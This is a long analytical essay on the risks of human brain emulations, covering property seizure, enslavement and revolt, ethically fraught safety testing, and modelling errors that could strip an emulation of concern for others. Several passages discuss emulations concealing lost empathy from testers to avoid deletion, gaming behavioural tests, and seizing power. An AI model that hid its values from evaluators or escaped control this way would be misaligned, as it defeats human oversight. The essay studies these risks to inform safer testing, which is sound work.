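Hanson expects the emulation economy to double every few weeks, and uses one month as his working figure. He also expects ordinary people to own a shrinking share of it. Suppose they own everything at the start, spend a fifth of their returns and reinvest the rest. Their wealth then doubles about every five weeks, while the economy doubles every month. They own about 19% of the economy after one year and less than 4% after two, although by then they are 600,000 times richer than when they started, at least if the prices of land and food haven't risen as fast.

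Robbing them would be less pointless than this makes it seem. Taking that last 4% would give the emulations only as much as a day and a half of normal growth, but at about 1,000 times human speed, they would experience that day and a half as more than four years. An economy that doubles every month would grow by less than 1% in each of their subjective years. To the emulations, the economy would seem fairly sluggish, and a rich and idle minority would have owned property in it since before most of them existed.

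High speed also weakens the social ties that Hanson relies on. The first emulations would have parents and friends who were still biological. Six months later, emulations would have lived through five subjective centuries, and many working ones might never have spoken to an ordinary person. Caplan argues in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on his blog Bet On It, that emulations would develop a separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations. He argues that this separation, their huge numbers and the wealth of people who contribute nothing would create the conditions for conflict between groups, perhaps even genocide. He applies this only to emulations that are psychologically human-like, and still expects robot-like ones to leave ordinary people in charge.

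In his review for Econlib, Caplan calculates that if each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of seizing ordinary people's property, the chance over one calendar year is about 40%. That figure requires about 100 generations a year (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), or one every ten subjective years at 1,000 times human speed. With thirty-year generations, the chance is about 15% in one year and 28% in two.

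The 0.5% figure is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that the risk is the same in every generation, whatever earlier generations did. Real societies differ in how well they protect property, so if fifty generations had left ordinary people alone, it would be reasonable to expect the fifty-first to do the same. The risk might instead grow with time, as Caplan expects, because ties to ordinary people would keep weakening. Either way, arrangements that look safe for a human lifetime would have to last one or two thousand subjective years, and very few property rights have lasted that long.

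Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic. He answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two he was describing. Caplan replied on Econlib that ordinary people would then probably be wiped out within a year, and asked Hanson to explain what was wrong with the argument if he disagreed.

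Caplan doesn't believe the economy would double every month. He expects zoning laws, shortages of materials and many other bottlenecks to prevent it, and puts the chance at one in a million even if emulations exist. Hanson answers that people could have said the same before farming or industry sped up growth. Slower growth wouldn't make ordinary people much safer, though. The speed at which emulations live weakens the comparison with retirees, and they could live just as fast in an economy that grew at 5% a year. If slow growth made the period last for decades, many more generations of emulations would come and go within one human lifetime.

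The comparison also works best for emulations that care about their own future. Someone who hopes for a long retirement has a reason to defend the rights of the retired, but the members of Shulman's superorganisms expect to end within hours and don't mind. A superorganism as a whole might still respect property because it feared other superorganisms, but they would be unlikely to feel threatened if it robbed ordinary people.

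Ordinary people could also die without anyone taking anything from them. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* describes Hanson's scenario as one in which some people live on their investments and everyone else dies out. It considers even this too optimistic, because clever emulations would find ways to capture the investors' income too. Hanson suggested in 1994 that governments could tax emulations and give the money to those who would otherwise lose. If nobody taxed emulations or gave anything away, people with no savings would starve once they could no longer find work, even if emulations respected property. Emulations could let this happen without ever breaking a law or wishing anyone harm.

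## The view that hostility would come from how emulations were treated

If ordinary people owned emulations and used them as they pleased, the emulations would have a motive to harm those people, even without any change of character. An emulated nurse whose employer will delete her after forty minutes of work is like a hostage whose kidnappers plan to kill her in forty minutes. Most hostages would lie, escape or fight if they could, and people would not call them inhuman for it.

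If the nurse fights only to get free, her hostility should end once she is free. A wish for revenge could last longer and extend to more people, because she might blame everyone who bought her work or voted for the laws that let her be owned. Most ordinary people would never own an emulation, so they have more to fear from her resentment than from her attempts to escape.

### What an owner could do to an emulation

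An accurate emulation would reproduce every brain process that might give a person feelings and interests. The main reason to doubt that it would have them is the theory that only living tissue can be conscious. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) think it reasonable to give at least a 50% probability that an emulation like the one they describe would be conscious and have interests that matter morally. They call it unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that its interests matter as much as a person's.

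A hypothetical example is Emma, an emulation that a company creates in about 2080. Its engineers scan thousands of volunteers, average many of the scans, and adjust the mixture by trial and error until it thinks coherently. To test whether Emma is safe, they let her believe she has escaped and give her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, they erase her memory, alter her and test her again. For office work, they repeatedly reset her to a state in which she thinks she has just had a nap and a nice holiday. Her copies go through about ten billion subjective years of testing before their final release. If there is even a 1% chance that they matter as much as people, the expected harm is equivalent to putting people through 100 million years of this treatment.

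Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in how Emma is treated, and most of them are also safety measures. Her makers deceive her because a mind that knew it was in a test could behave well until its release. They monitor her thoughts without her consent for the same reason. They brainwash her by deleting beliefs that might lead her to resist, such as the belief that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems. They confine her, stunt her ability to improve herself, and destroy versions of her that fail. They make her suffer bereavement and social exclusion to check that she would stay loyal. The other three wrongs are creating her for their own ends while knowing how she will be treated, making her work without fair pay, and giving her no say in the laws she lives under.

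Kinder versions of the process have problems too. The company could give Emma pleasure to make up for the harm, but that wouldn't excuse it, just as a man can't excuse punching a colleague by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise. Pleasure for later copies also wouldn't compensate those the company had already deleted. Engineers could try to make Emma love her work, but they don't know how to build in such values from the start, so they would have to use the same manipulation they were trying to justify. Her consent wouldn't justify it either, because the process that made her willing would have begun before she could agree to it.

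Bradley and Saad conclude there is a strong presumption against creating minds like Emma and making them safe in this way. They want developers to wait until somebody has an ethical method, though they don't claim that one is impossible.

Some of these objections are weaker for an accurate copy of one person. An emulation of the nurse would think coherently from the start, and the nurse could read the terms before her scan. She could even agree to some deception, as volunteers in psychology experiments do. But her agreement would cover only what the company had told her. Her emulation would remember any promises the company broke, as well as having had a home, a salary and a vote.

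Safety tests of this kind would be hard to interpret. If the emulated nurse takes an apparent chance to escape, the testers learn that she wants to leave, as any prisoner might, but not whether she would hurt anybody once she was out. If the testers then edit her until she stays, they may make her easier to manage but also give later copies a good reason to be angry if those copies ever read the records.

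### Whether people would sympathise

In 2016, Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson argued over how people would treat emulations. Caplan expected a large majority to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He thought human sympathy evolved to help people cooperate with one another, so most people, and therefore most legal systems, would not count emulations as human. In his view, the first owners could choose docile people to copy and would decide what circumstances the copies woke up in.

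Caplan also thinks that, moral and legal barriers aside, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that employers don't know how much the workers can do. Copying emulations would solve that problem, because an owner could threaten a few dozen copies with death, see what they achieved, and demand the same from all the others on pain of torture. Caplan doesn't fear a rebellion, because he expects owners to breed emulations for docility, as farmers breed animals. He considers this a great outcome because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

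On Econlib, he predicted that people would treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like videogame characters. He cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as people learn that somebody is a machine. A reader objected that these episodes are fiction, and mentioned a story in which a human feels terrible guilt after hurting a robot.

Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias with survey evidence. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked website visitors to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a chimpanzee, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Respondents answered one question per survey, such as which character was more able to feel pain, for all 78 possible pairs. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys, covering 18 mental capacities and six personal judgements.

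The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across characters. One factor, which they called experience, accounted for 88% of the variation and included hunger, pain, joy and consciousness. Another, agency, accounted for 8% and included self-control, planning and morality. The more experience people attributed to a character, the more it would pain them to harm it (a correlation of 0.85).

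Hanson reasoned that if people cared as much as Caplan thinks about whether a mind runs on flesh or silicon, the survey would have found another large factor. He expected emulations to convince the public quickly, because they could describe their pains and pleasures better than most people can. He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that a larger survey would find people unwilling to hurt characters like the robots in *Westworld*. Caplan declined, saying that he gave little weight to any one paper and that survey answers might not predict behavior.

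The survey is weak evidence for Hanson's conclusion. Kismet was the only machine among its thirteen characters, so a prejudice against machines could hardly have appeared as a separate factor. Later experiments test the question more directly. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, 3,455 participants imagined AI systems indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and functioning. On average, they judged even the most advanced systems to be about as conscious as an ant. This favours Caplan, because participants did not consider the systems as conscious as people even when they behaved exactly like people.

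However, participants gave higher ratings to a system that was an exact digital copy of a human brain. The largest increase came when the system had gradually changed from a human into an AI and kept its memories. An emulation would be such a copy and would at least keep its original's memories, so it might receive more sympathy than other machines. Participants also disagreed widely about the most advanced systems. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2023, while 69% supported banning it. With opinion so divided, some emulations might have devoted friends while others had owners who saw them as appliances.

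### Whether slavery would pay

Hanson also doubted that slavery would be profitable, regardless of how people felt about it. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, he distinguishes several arrangements that people have called slavery. Under full control, an owner dictates a slave's actions and enforces orders with pain, which suited galley rowing and cotton picking. Slaves in more complex jobs often had more freedom and kept some of their earnings, because their owners needed them to be attentive or creative. Debtors have even more freedom and only have to repay what they owe. Hanson expects most emulations to do complex work, and thinks debt would motivate them well enough to do it.

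As a counterexample, Caplan points out on Econlib that Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed to build a bomb in time, and they built one. But according to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Caplan also conceded that slaves in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany were normally unproductive.

Hanson's history contains mistakes. He put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, but *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016) gives figures from 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Hanson also suggested that poor credit markets might explain why owners didn't turn their slaves into debtors. Hansen replies that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves. Slavery can therefore be very common even where lenders are plentiful.

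Hanson found no data on whether slave owners valued docility, and thinks the literature gives it little emphasis. But he reports that Southern buyers paid more for slaves guaranteed not to run away, which suggests they valued something close to docility. Caplan adds that owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile.

Hanson argues more convincingly that because the first scans would destroy the brain, volunteers would agree to be scanned only if they expected decent treatment, and anyone who wanted slaves would have to kill people to get them. This protects the first emulations as long as promises to them are kept, but an emulation can't back out of an agreement if someone sells or steals its saved state. Hanson acknowledges that if the law allowed slavery, one productive slave could supply copies for a whole industry.

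One of Caplan's readers pointed out that if emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, an owner who checks on them once a day sees them only once every 2.7 subjective years. The day-to-day managers would therefore have to be emulations too. The reader expected these managers to empathize with their emulated workers, but was less sure they would empathize with humans.

Caplan and Hanson each base their case for safety on an assumption the other rejects. Caplan expects emulations to be enslaved but too docile to rebel, while Hanson expects them to have ordinary tempers but mostly not to be slaves. If Hanson is right about their personalities and Caplan is right about their treatment, vast numbers of capable, strong-willed emulations would be enslaved.

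### When oppressed groups fight

Even terrible treatment usually doesn't lead to revolt. Jones (2022), in *Into the Depths*, reports the historian Rebecca Hall's finding that captives rose up on about one in ten transatlantic slave ships. Marcum and Skarbek (2014), in *Why didn’t slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?*, argue that each captive had a reason to leave the fighting to others, because all the captives would benefit if the crew lost, but crews tortured and killed those who conspired against them. Revolts were easier to organise when the captives were fewer and had more in common.

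A thousand copies of the nurse would have more in common than any group of captives ever did. Each could expect the others to reason as she did, so she would know that if she left the fighting to others, they would probably do the same and nobody would fight. That would remove much of the temptation to hold back. But owners could return every suspected plotter to a state saved before the plot, a power no slave-ship captain had.

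Failed revolts can still be expensive for the people who put them down. The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery* reports that slave traders took precautions that included doubling their crews, and it cites the historian Richardson's estimate that resistance saved about a million Africans from being shipped across the Atlantic. Similar precautions would reduce the profits that Caplan expects from enslaving emulations.

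Research on civil wars gives a better idea of which grievances lead to violence. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) used worldwide data from 1946 to 2005 and found that politically relevant ethnic groups were more likely to fight the government if it excluded them from power, especially if they had lost power recently. Groups that could mobilise more easily, or had fought before, were also more likely to rebel. Many other groups with grievances never produced a rebel organisation.

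The finding about recent loss is worrying for emulations. Among humans, the memory of lost power fades over generations. But if a company keeps starting copies from the same saved state, each copy will remember being a free citizen yesterday, even if the original lived a century ago.

*Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) examines 15 civil wars that began after the Cold War. In nine of them, excluded groups had first organised to demand redress. In the other six, earlier fighting had caused the exclusion, so grievance over exclusion did not start the conflict. Because the study covers only wars, it doesn't show how often excluded groups stay peaceful. In the nine cases, conflict escalated after governments used force indiscriminately or wavered between concessions and refusals. An operator who deleted every copy of an emulation because one copy had attacked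 somebody would be making the same mistake of using force indiscriminately.

### After emancipation

People have often feared that freed slaves would take revenge. The end of slavery in the United States in 1865 freed about four million people. Most of them looked for lost relatives, paid work, land and schools, and white Southerners committed most of the racial violence in the years that followed. But the freed people had little power to take revenge on a large scale, so their restraint is limited evidence of how emulations would act if they became stronger than their former owners.

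In Haiti, former slaves did win that power. After they defeated the French and declared independence in 1804, their leader Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of most of the remaining French colonists, several thousand people. The killings followed more than a decade of war, and came soon after Napoleon had sent an army to retake the colony and restored slavery in Guadeloupe. A few years earlier Toussaint Louverture, himself a former slave, had encouraged white planters to return and run their estates. The fear that the French would enslave them again may therefore have mattered as much as anger about the past.

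South Africa's Black majority gained political power in 1994, after decades of apartheid, without mass reprisals. The new government set up a commission that offered amnesty to people who confessed to political crimes, and most white South Africans kept their property. The white government had negotiated that settlement while it still controlled an army and much of the economy. Ordinary people might do as well if they freed emulations while they still had bargaining power, and worse if they waited until emulations could free themselves.

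Emulations that came to dominate the world but had no grievance against ordinary people would have several reasons to look after them. Doing so might take only a tiny share of their resources. They might feel they owed something to their originals and their originals' families, or value biological humans as people now value rare species. They might respect the law, much as many countries keep a royal family they could easily abolish. The two populations could govern themselves separately, with ordinary people keeping the Earth and emulations settling elsewhere.

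Emulations could also decide that ordinary people were a waste of resources. If the land and energy that keep one biological person happy could support a thousand equally happy emulations, a ruler who wanted as much happiness as possible would choose the emulations. This ruler could phase ordinary people out humanely, for example by limiting births. Most human beings don't reason this way about their own families, and accurate emulations would share their reluctance. But few people, even generous ones, would spend a trillion dollars to give one stranger a good life.

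### Rights that multiply

Freeing emulations would remove their most obvious reason to attack people, but it would also give them power. If a democracy with 50 million ordinary voters gave every emulation a vote and let it copy itself, a single emulation could become 67 million voters after 26 doublings. They might all be decent people with no complaint against anyone, and still vote for policies that ordinary people would find intolerable. Different rules about voting and copying could reduce this risk, though emulations might resent those rules.

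Giving emulations the right to own property would transfer power to them less predictably. If they could copy themselves freely and wages fell to the cost of their hardware, as Hanson expects, most could save almost nothing. A few with rare skills, or with enforceable rights over copies of themselves, could become richer than any ordinary person.

Other rights, such as protection from torture and the right to refuse a job or to stop running, would give emulations no control over anyone. They would deal with several of the worst grievances while leaving ordinary people in charge of the government. They wouldn't satisfy an emulation that wanted to be a full citizen, as its original had been.

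A government that gave emulations the vote and later took it away, alarmed by their numbers, might be in more danger than one that had never let them vote. The emulations would have recently lost power, which Cederman and colleagues link to rebellion, and they would already have learned to organise as voters.

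## Whether an imperfect copy could lose its concern for others

Even a perfect copy of an ordinary person could seize power or take revenge on its owners. But the first human emulations will probably be imperfect, and the first-minute argument gives no reason to trust them because it assumes an accurate copy. If a scanner mismeasures how strongly one neuron affects another, the emulation starts in the wrong state. If a modeller leaves out a hormone, the rule that updates the emulation's state is wrong, and the emulation can move further from the original person at every step.

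A copy might be accurate enough to do the nurse's job but not accurate enough to keep her kindness. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, warn that a copied brain can behave in unintended ways if its makers get physical details wrong. How much this matters depends on which details make people care about one another, and on whether anyone would notice a mistake in them.

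### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which others, and how many synapses join each pair. Technicians usually trace it from electron-microscope images. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these images contain very little information about which chemicals a neuron releases, which receptors detect them, or which channels carry electric charge in and out of the cell. These features help determine how strong each connection is and how readily each neuron fires. Without this information, modellers often estimate a connection's strength from the number of its synapses. The images also tend not to show gap junctions, which pass electrical signals directly between neurons.

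Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond to signals. They include serotonin, dopamine and many neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules). Mandelbaum reports in *Everything and More* that they act on every neuron and synapse in the roundworm *C. elegans*, and that they can switch a whole circuit on or off. Hormones from the adrenal and sex glands don't appear in a connectome either, though testosterone and cortisol levels help predict aggression. Drugs can quickly make people sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing any wiring. Two brains with the same connectome could therefore be in very different moods.

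Zanichelli and colleagues describe a direct test in worms, in which researchers used light to activate individual neurons and recorded which others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring diagram, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute concludes that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole animal behaving.

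A connectome also records a brain's connections at a single moment, but it doesn't include the rules by which experience strengthens some and weakens others. If modellers got those rules wrong, the emulated nurse might wake up still loving everyone the original nurse loved, but then form no new attachments or lose the old ones unusually fast.

### Errors that would not affect conversation

A connectome leaves out brain chemistry that influences how much people care about one another's pain. In 2015 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues reported experiments in which 175 healthy volunteers could earn money by accepting electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. On a placebo, volunteers gave up about 35 pence per shock to protect themselves and 44 pence to protect the stranger. After one dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, they gave up about 60 and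 73 pence. Levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, reduced the extra concern for the stranger. Neither drug changed how painful the shocks felt.

These shifts were modest and ended when the drugs wore off. But a modeller who set an emulation's serotonin or dopamine system slightly wrong might cause a similar, permanent shift in either direction.

Suppose the nurse gets out of bed for a patient whenever k × p is greater than e, where p is the patient's pain, e is the effort of getting up, and k is how much she cares. If k = 2 and e = 5, she gets up for a patient whose pain is 3, because k × p is 6. If a copying error reduces k by a fifth, to 1.6, k × p is only 4.8 and her emulation stays in bed. The emulation would still judge the pain to be 3 and could still explain why a good nurse would go. It would still get up for a patient whose pain was 8. Only patients in moderate pain would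 suffer from the error, so a supervisor who watched how the emulation handled emergencies would see nothing wrong.

This would make the emulation more indifferent but not cruel, though an error that increased aggression might come closer to cruelty.

### Brain models in 2025 and 2026

No existing model is detailed enough for anyone to test whether concern for others survives copying. Zanichelli and colleagues assess work on five species, and the table gives an example of what modellers have achieved with each.

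| Species | Neurons | What the model reproduced | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | Crawling in zigzags towards a chemical | More than half the neurons, and all neuropeptides |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Using sight to hold its position in moving water | Individual neurons, and most other behaviour |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Brain responses involved in feeding and grooming | Learning, hormones and gap junctions |
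| Mouse | about 70 million | Responses of part of the visual cortex to moving patterns | The rest of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | No particular behaviour; trial runs tested whether computers could handle the scale | The wiring of an actual human brain |

The fruit fly has the largest brain anyone has mapped completely, down to the synapses. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues used the map of a female fly's brain to build a computer simulation with about 127,400 neurons and 50 million connections. They estimated the strength of each connection from synapse counts and tuned only one number, which scaled all the strengths together. Experiments on real flies matched 91% of the model's 164 predictions, most of them about feeding and grooming.

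The modellers got this result while treating neurons that release dopamine and serotonin as if they simply excited their neighbours, and while leaving every neuron silent until something stimulated it. A brain model can therefore do well on one set of behaviours with almost none of the chemistry of mood. Feeding and grooming are simpler than a nurse's work, but the result shows that success at one task is poor evidence about the rest of a mind.

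In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of Shiu's model in a virtual body. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claim that it connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. In Eon's system, a few of these steer software that engineers had already trained to walk like a fly. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and what the fly sees has little effect on what it does.

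Eon also says that internal states, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing from its virtual fly. A real fly responds differently to the same taste when it is hungry, and flies kept alone can become more aggressive. The virtual fly does not get hungry, and a week alone would not make it more aggressive. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was not a "full blown copy of a fly" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). By September, hobbyists had put versions of the fly's brain into video games and trading bots. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) says this is not mind uploading.

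A newer map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, covers a female fly's brain and nerve cord and traces their links to muscles and organs. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the neurons that control a body part usually get their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part, while central brain regions influence them only weakly. In flies, at least, a scan of the brain alone would miss much of what controls behaviour. Researchers still need to confirm the map's predictions with experiments, because they have already found mismatches between anatomy and function in flies and worms.

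Work on mice is much further from a whole brain. The largest piece reconstructed in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of those neurons. In humans, researchers have imaged a similar volume, about 0.00007% of the brain, and fully checked 104 neurons.

Other researchers train models on recordings from living brains instead of mapping the wiring. 凤凰网's *Claude开始克隆大脑了！三夜造出“数字鼠”，黑客帝国既视感* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, describes an experiment by Gabriel Ocana-Santero of Oxford. He put a live mouse in a dark box with four screens and gave an AI system, Claude Opus 5, control of what the mouse saw and heard. Over three nights the system built a "digital mouse" from brain and muscle signals, movement data and video. Before each stimulus it predicted how the real mouse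 would react, and afterwards it corrected the model. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night.

Stanford researchers plan to build something similar for people, a digital twin of the human brain trained on five years of data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Such models may become very good at predicting behaviour, but like the language model trained on a diary, they could fail in unfamiliar situations.

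Emulating a human brain is probably still a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. AI systems that can run experiments overnight may shorten that. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main obstacle. It compares 12 landmark simulations and finds them strong on connectivity but weakly tested against behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues add that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. A laboratory therefore can't tell which details it could safely leave out of an emulation.

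### Patients who lost concern for others

Neurologists have seen patients lose concern for others while keeping other abilities. Many of these patients have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient called EVR, who had surgery for a tumour in this area at 35. His intelligence remained well above average, but he lost his job, his savings and two marriages. In later tests he gave good answers to questions about moral dilemmas and social situations. He mainly damaged his own life and was no danger to the public.

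In 2007, Michael Koenigs and his colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage on both sides of this region. The patients were more willing to approve of personally killing one person to save several others than were healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the brain. They answered most other dilemmas normally. They weighed harm differently, but this isn't selfishness, since the killing would save lives.

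Damage in early childhood seems to do more harm. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and others described two adults who had prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Although both had normal basic mental abilities and grew up in stable homes with well-behaved siblings, they lied, stole and assaulted people, and showed little or no remorse. Unlike EVR, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning.

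Two patients could be unusual for many reasons, but Bradley Taber-Thomas and his colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger group in 2014. Patients injured during childhood were more likely to endorse breaking rules or hurting people for their own benefit, while patients injured as adults rejected this as often as healthy people did. An emulation of an adult would start with what the original person had learned about right and wrong, so a fault in this region should make it more like EVR than like the patients injured as infants. The same fault would be more worrying in an emulation of a child, which would start with less of that learning.

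Frontotemporal dementia destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes, and its behavioural form often changes people's character while their memory is still fairly good. In 2005 Mario Mendez and his colleagues found sociopathic behaviour, such as assaults and unwanted sexual acts, in 16 of 28 patients with frontotemporal dementia, compared with 2 of 29 with Alzheimer's disease. The 16 knew their acts were wrong and said they were sorry, but showed no concern about the consequences.

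Madeleine Liljegren and her colleagues searched the records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic in 2015. Of the 171 patients with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, 64 (37%) had shown criminal behaviour that began during the illness, compared with 42 (8%) of the 545 with Alzheimer's disease. Most of it was fairly minor, such as theft, traffic offences, trespassing and urinating in public. Only about 6% of the patients with the behavioural form had been violent.

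Damage to different parts of the brain can have similar effects on behaviour. In 2018 Ryan Darby and his colleagues mapped brain lesions in 17 patients whose criminal behaviour was linked in time to the damage. The lesions had no single location in common, but all lay in areas connected to the same network, and a second group of 23 cases gave similar results. The network includes regions involved in moral judgement, weighing up rewards, and understanding what other people think. It does not include the regions most associated with empathy, which suggests that a person could feel others' distress normally and still fail to act on it. An emulation with accurate empathy could therefore still be dangerous if it had a fault in this network.

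Darby's team selected patients who had committed crimes, so the 17 cases can't be used to estimate how often such lesions lead to crime. Most people with damage in these areas never commit crimes. Jordan Grafman and his colleagues found in 1996 that, among 279 American veterans with penetrating head wounds from Vietnam, those with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes were more aggressive than the others. But their aggression usually involved arguments and threats rather than physical attacks.

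Very few patients who lose concern for others after brain damage resemble a calculating enemy of humanity. Many are impulsive and get caught, and others are so apathetic that they hardly start anything. One reason is that the damaged tissue also helps people think about consequences, so these patients tend to lose prudence along with concern.

A modelling error might not have this convenient effect. A tumour destroys tissue in one place, but a wrong assumption about one kind of receptor would affect every part of the brain where that receptor occurs, and could weaken concern while sparing planning. Some people with psychopathy plan carefully and care very little about others, so a human brain can support that combination. But no patient has had the kind of damage a modelling error would cause, so it is impossible to say how likely this result would be.

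### Why most bad copies would be easy to spot

In Extropy (1994), Hanson predicted that most brain models that were not quite good enough would probably "go crazy or attempt suicide". He gave the example of modellers getting wrong how hormones regulate emotions. He expected the same of an accurate emulation without some connection to the world, though he thought even crude eyes and fingers might be enough to make its life worth living.

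This is a plausible guess, because a brain can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right. Mandelbaum suspects that an emulation made from a connectome alone might be even less of a threat. If motives depend on feelings, and feelings depend on chemistry that the connectome leaves out, it might want nothing and do nothing. In his view, it would be a giant calculator that nobody knew how to operate. Leaving out a lot of the brain could therefore be safer than copying it with a small error, because a mind with no motives has no reason to harm anyone.

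Laboratories would discard emulations that failed, which could make callous ones a larger share of those they kept. Suppose engineers make 1,000 imperfect emulations. Of these, 985 are incoherent, suicidal or inert, 14 work well and are as kind as their originals, and one works well but cares about nobody. Once the engineers discard the 985, the callous emulation is one of 15 rather than one of 1,000, and it may be the one they copy a million times.

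These numbers are invented, and the real share of callous emulations could be much smaller. The example shows only that Hanson's prediction is less reassuring than it seems. Engineers would notice madness because mad emulations can't work, but testing for good work wouldn't remove an emulation that worked well without caring about anyone.

### Comparing a copy with its original

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that the obvious test of an emulation, whether it behaves like the person it came from, can be misleading. They attached the connectome of a worm, which has 302 neurons, to a virtual fly. Sensors in the fly's body sent signals to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. A separate artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs.

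The result walked very much like a real fly, even though worms have no legs. All the learning happened in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues say a randomly wired brain could have done as well. Srinivas Turaga, an outside expert whom The Transmitter consulted, suspected that the same might be true of Eon's fly.

Human emulations could have the same problem if engineers filled gaps in a scan by adjusting the program until it acted like the original person. If they adjusted it to match recordings of the nurse comforting patients, it would comfort patients in similar situations whether or not the scan had captured her kindness. Testers could guard against this by setting aside some recordings for the test. They could also scramble the connections in a second copy of the scan, adjust it in the same way, and give it the same test. If the scrambled copy also passed, the adjustments alone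 would be enough to pass, so the result wouldn't show that the scan had captured her kindness.

Conversation would be a particularly weak test of whether an emulation still cared about others. EVR could discuss moral problems sensibly, and an emulation with its original's memory and intelligence would know what a kind person is supposed to say. If it had lost its concern for people but could still plan, it would also have a reason to hide the loss from anyone who might delete it. Concern would be harder to fake in choices that required the emulation to give something up, especially if it didn't know anyone was watching.

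Testers might also measure involuntary reactions. Damasio and his colleagues reported in 1990 that patients with damage like EVR's showed almost no change in skin conductance, a measure of sweating, when they looked at disturbing pictures in silence, but reacted normally when asked to talk about what they saw. An emulation with a simulated body could take the same test, and testers could compare its results with those of its original.

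Friends and relatives might notice changes in an emulation that strangers would miss. People with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia often don't realise that they have changed, and a husband, wife or child is usually the first to notice. Doctors who didn't know the patient before the illness may mistake it for depression. But a grieving family might badly want to believe that the emulation was the person they had lost, and the emulation would know how to reassure them.

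If scanning destroys the brain, testers have to gather all their evidence about the original person before the scan. Suppose she gets up for 90% of the night calls she could reasonably ignore, and her emulation gets up for 80%. With 20 calls each, she would be expected to get up for 18 and the emulation for 16, a difference that chance could easily produce. Testers would need about 200 calls for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

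Testers could easily measure the emulation's rate by running the same night thousands of times from a saved state, with different random noise each time. The emulation would never remember the test. Even if testers knew its rate exactly, they would still need records of the original person's responses to about 110 comparable calls. Few people have left that much evidence of what they do when nobody would blame them for staying in bed.

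Comparing brain activity directly would be harder still. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study in which researchers recorded 596 neurons in eight patients during brain surgery. A single probe recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time for 10 to 20 minutes, a tiny sample of a human brain. Even a good match would not be conclusive, because different settings of a model's neurons and synapses can produce very similar activity. Less precise scans can cover the whole brain but can't pick out single neurons.

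If the scan left the original person alive, testers could better compare her with the copy. They could give both the same choices, and she could question the copy about things nobody else knew. But the two would immediately start having different experiences, so testers would have to compare patterns over many choices.

Faults in how an emulation learns would take longest to appear, because it could pass every test in its first week and still come to care less about others over the next year. At 1,000 times human speed, testers could observe a subjective year in less than nine hours. If the emulated nurse cared less about her patients by the end, they would still have to work out whether the copy was faulty or whether the same year would have changed the original too.

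## How far adult character changes over long lives and in isolation

A hard year on night shifts can wear down a kind nurse, and it should do the same to an accurate emulation of her. Nobody can observe an emulation for a year yet. Psychologists' records of human lives cover several decades at most, so they are a fair guide to an emulation's first few subjective decades but a poor guide to its ten-thousandth year.

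### Personality over decades

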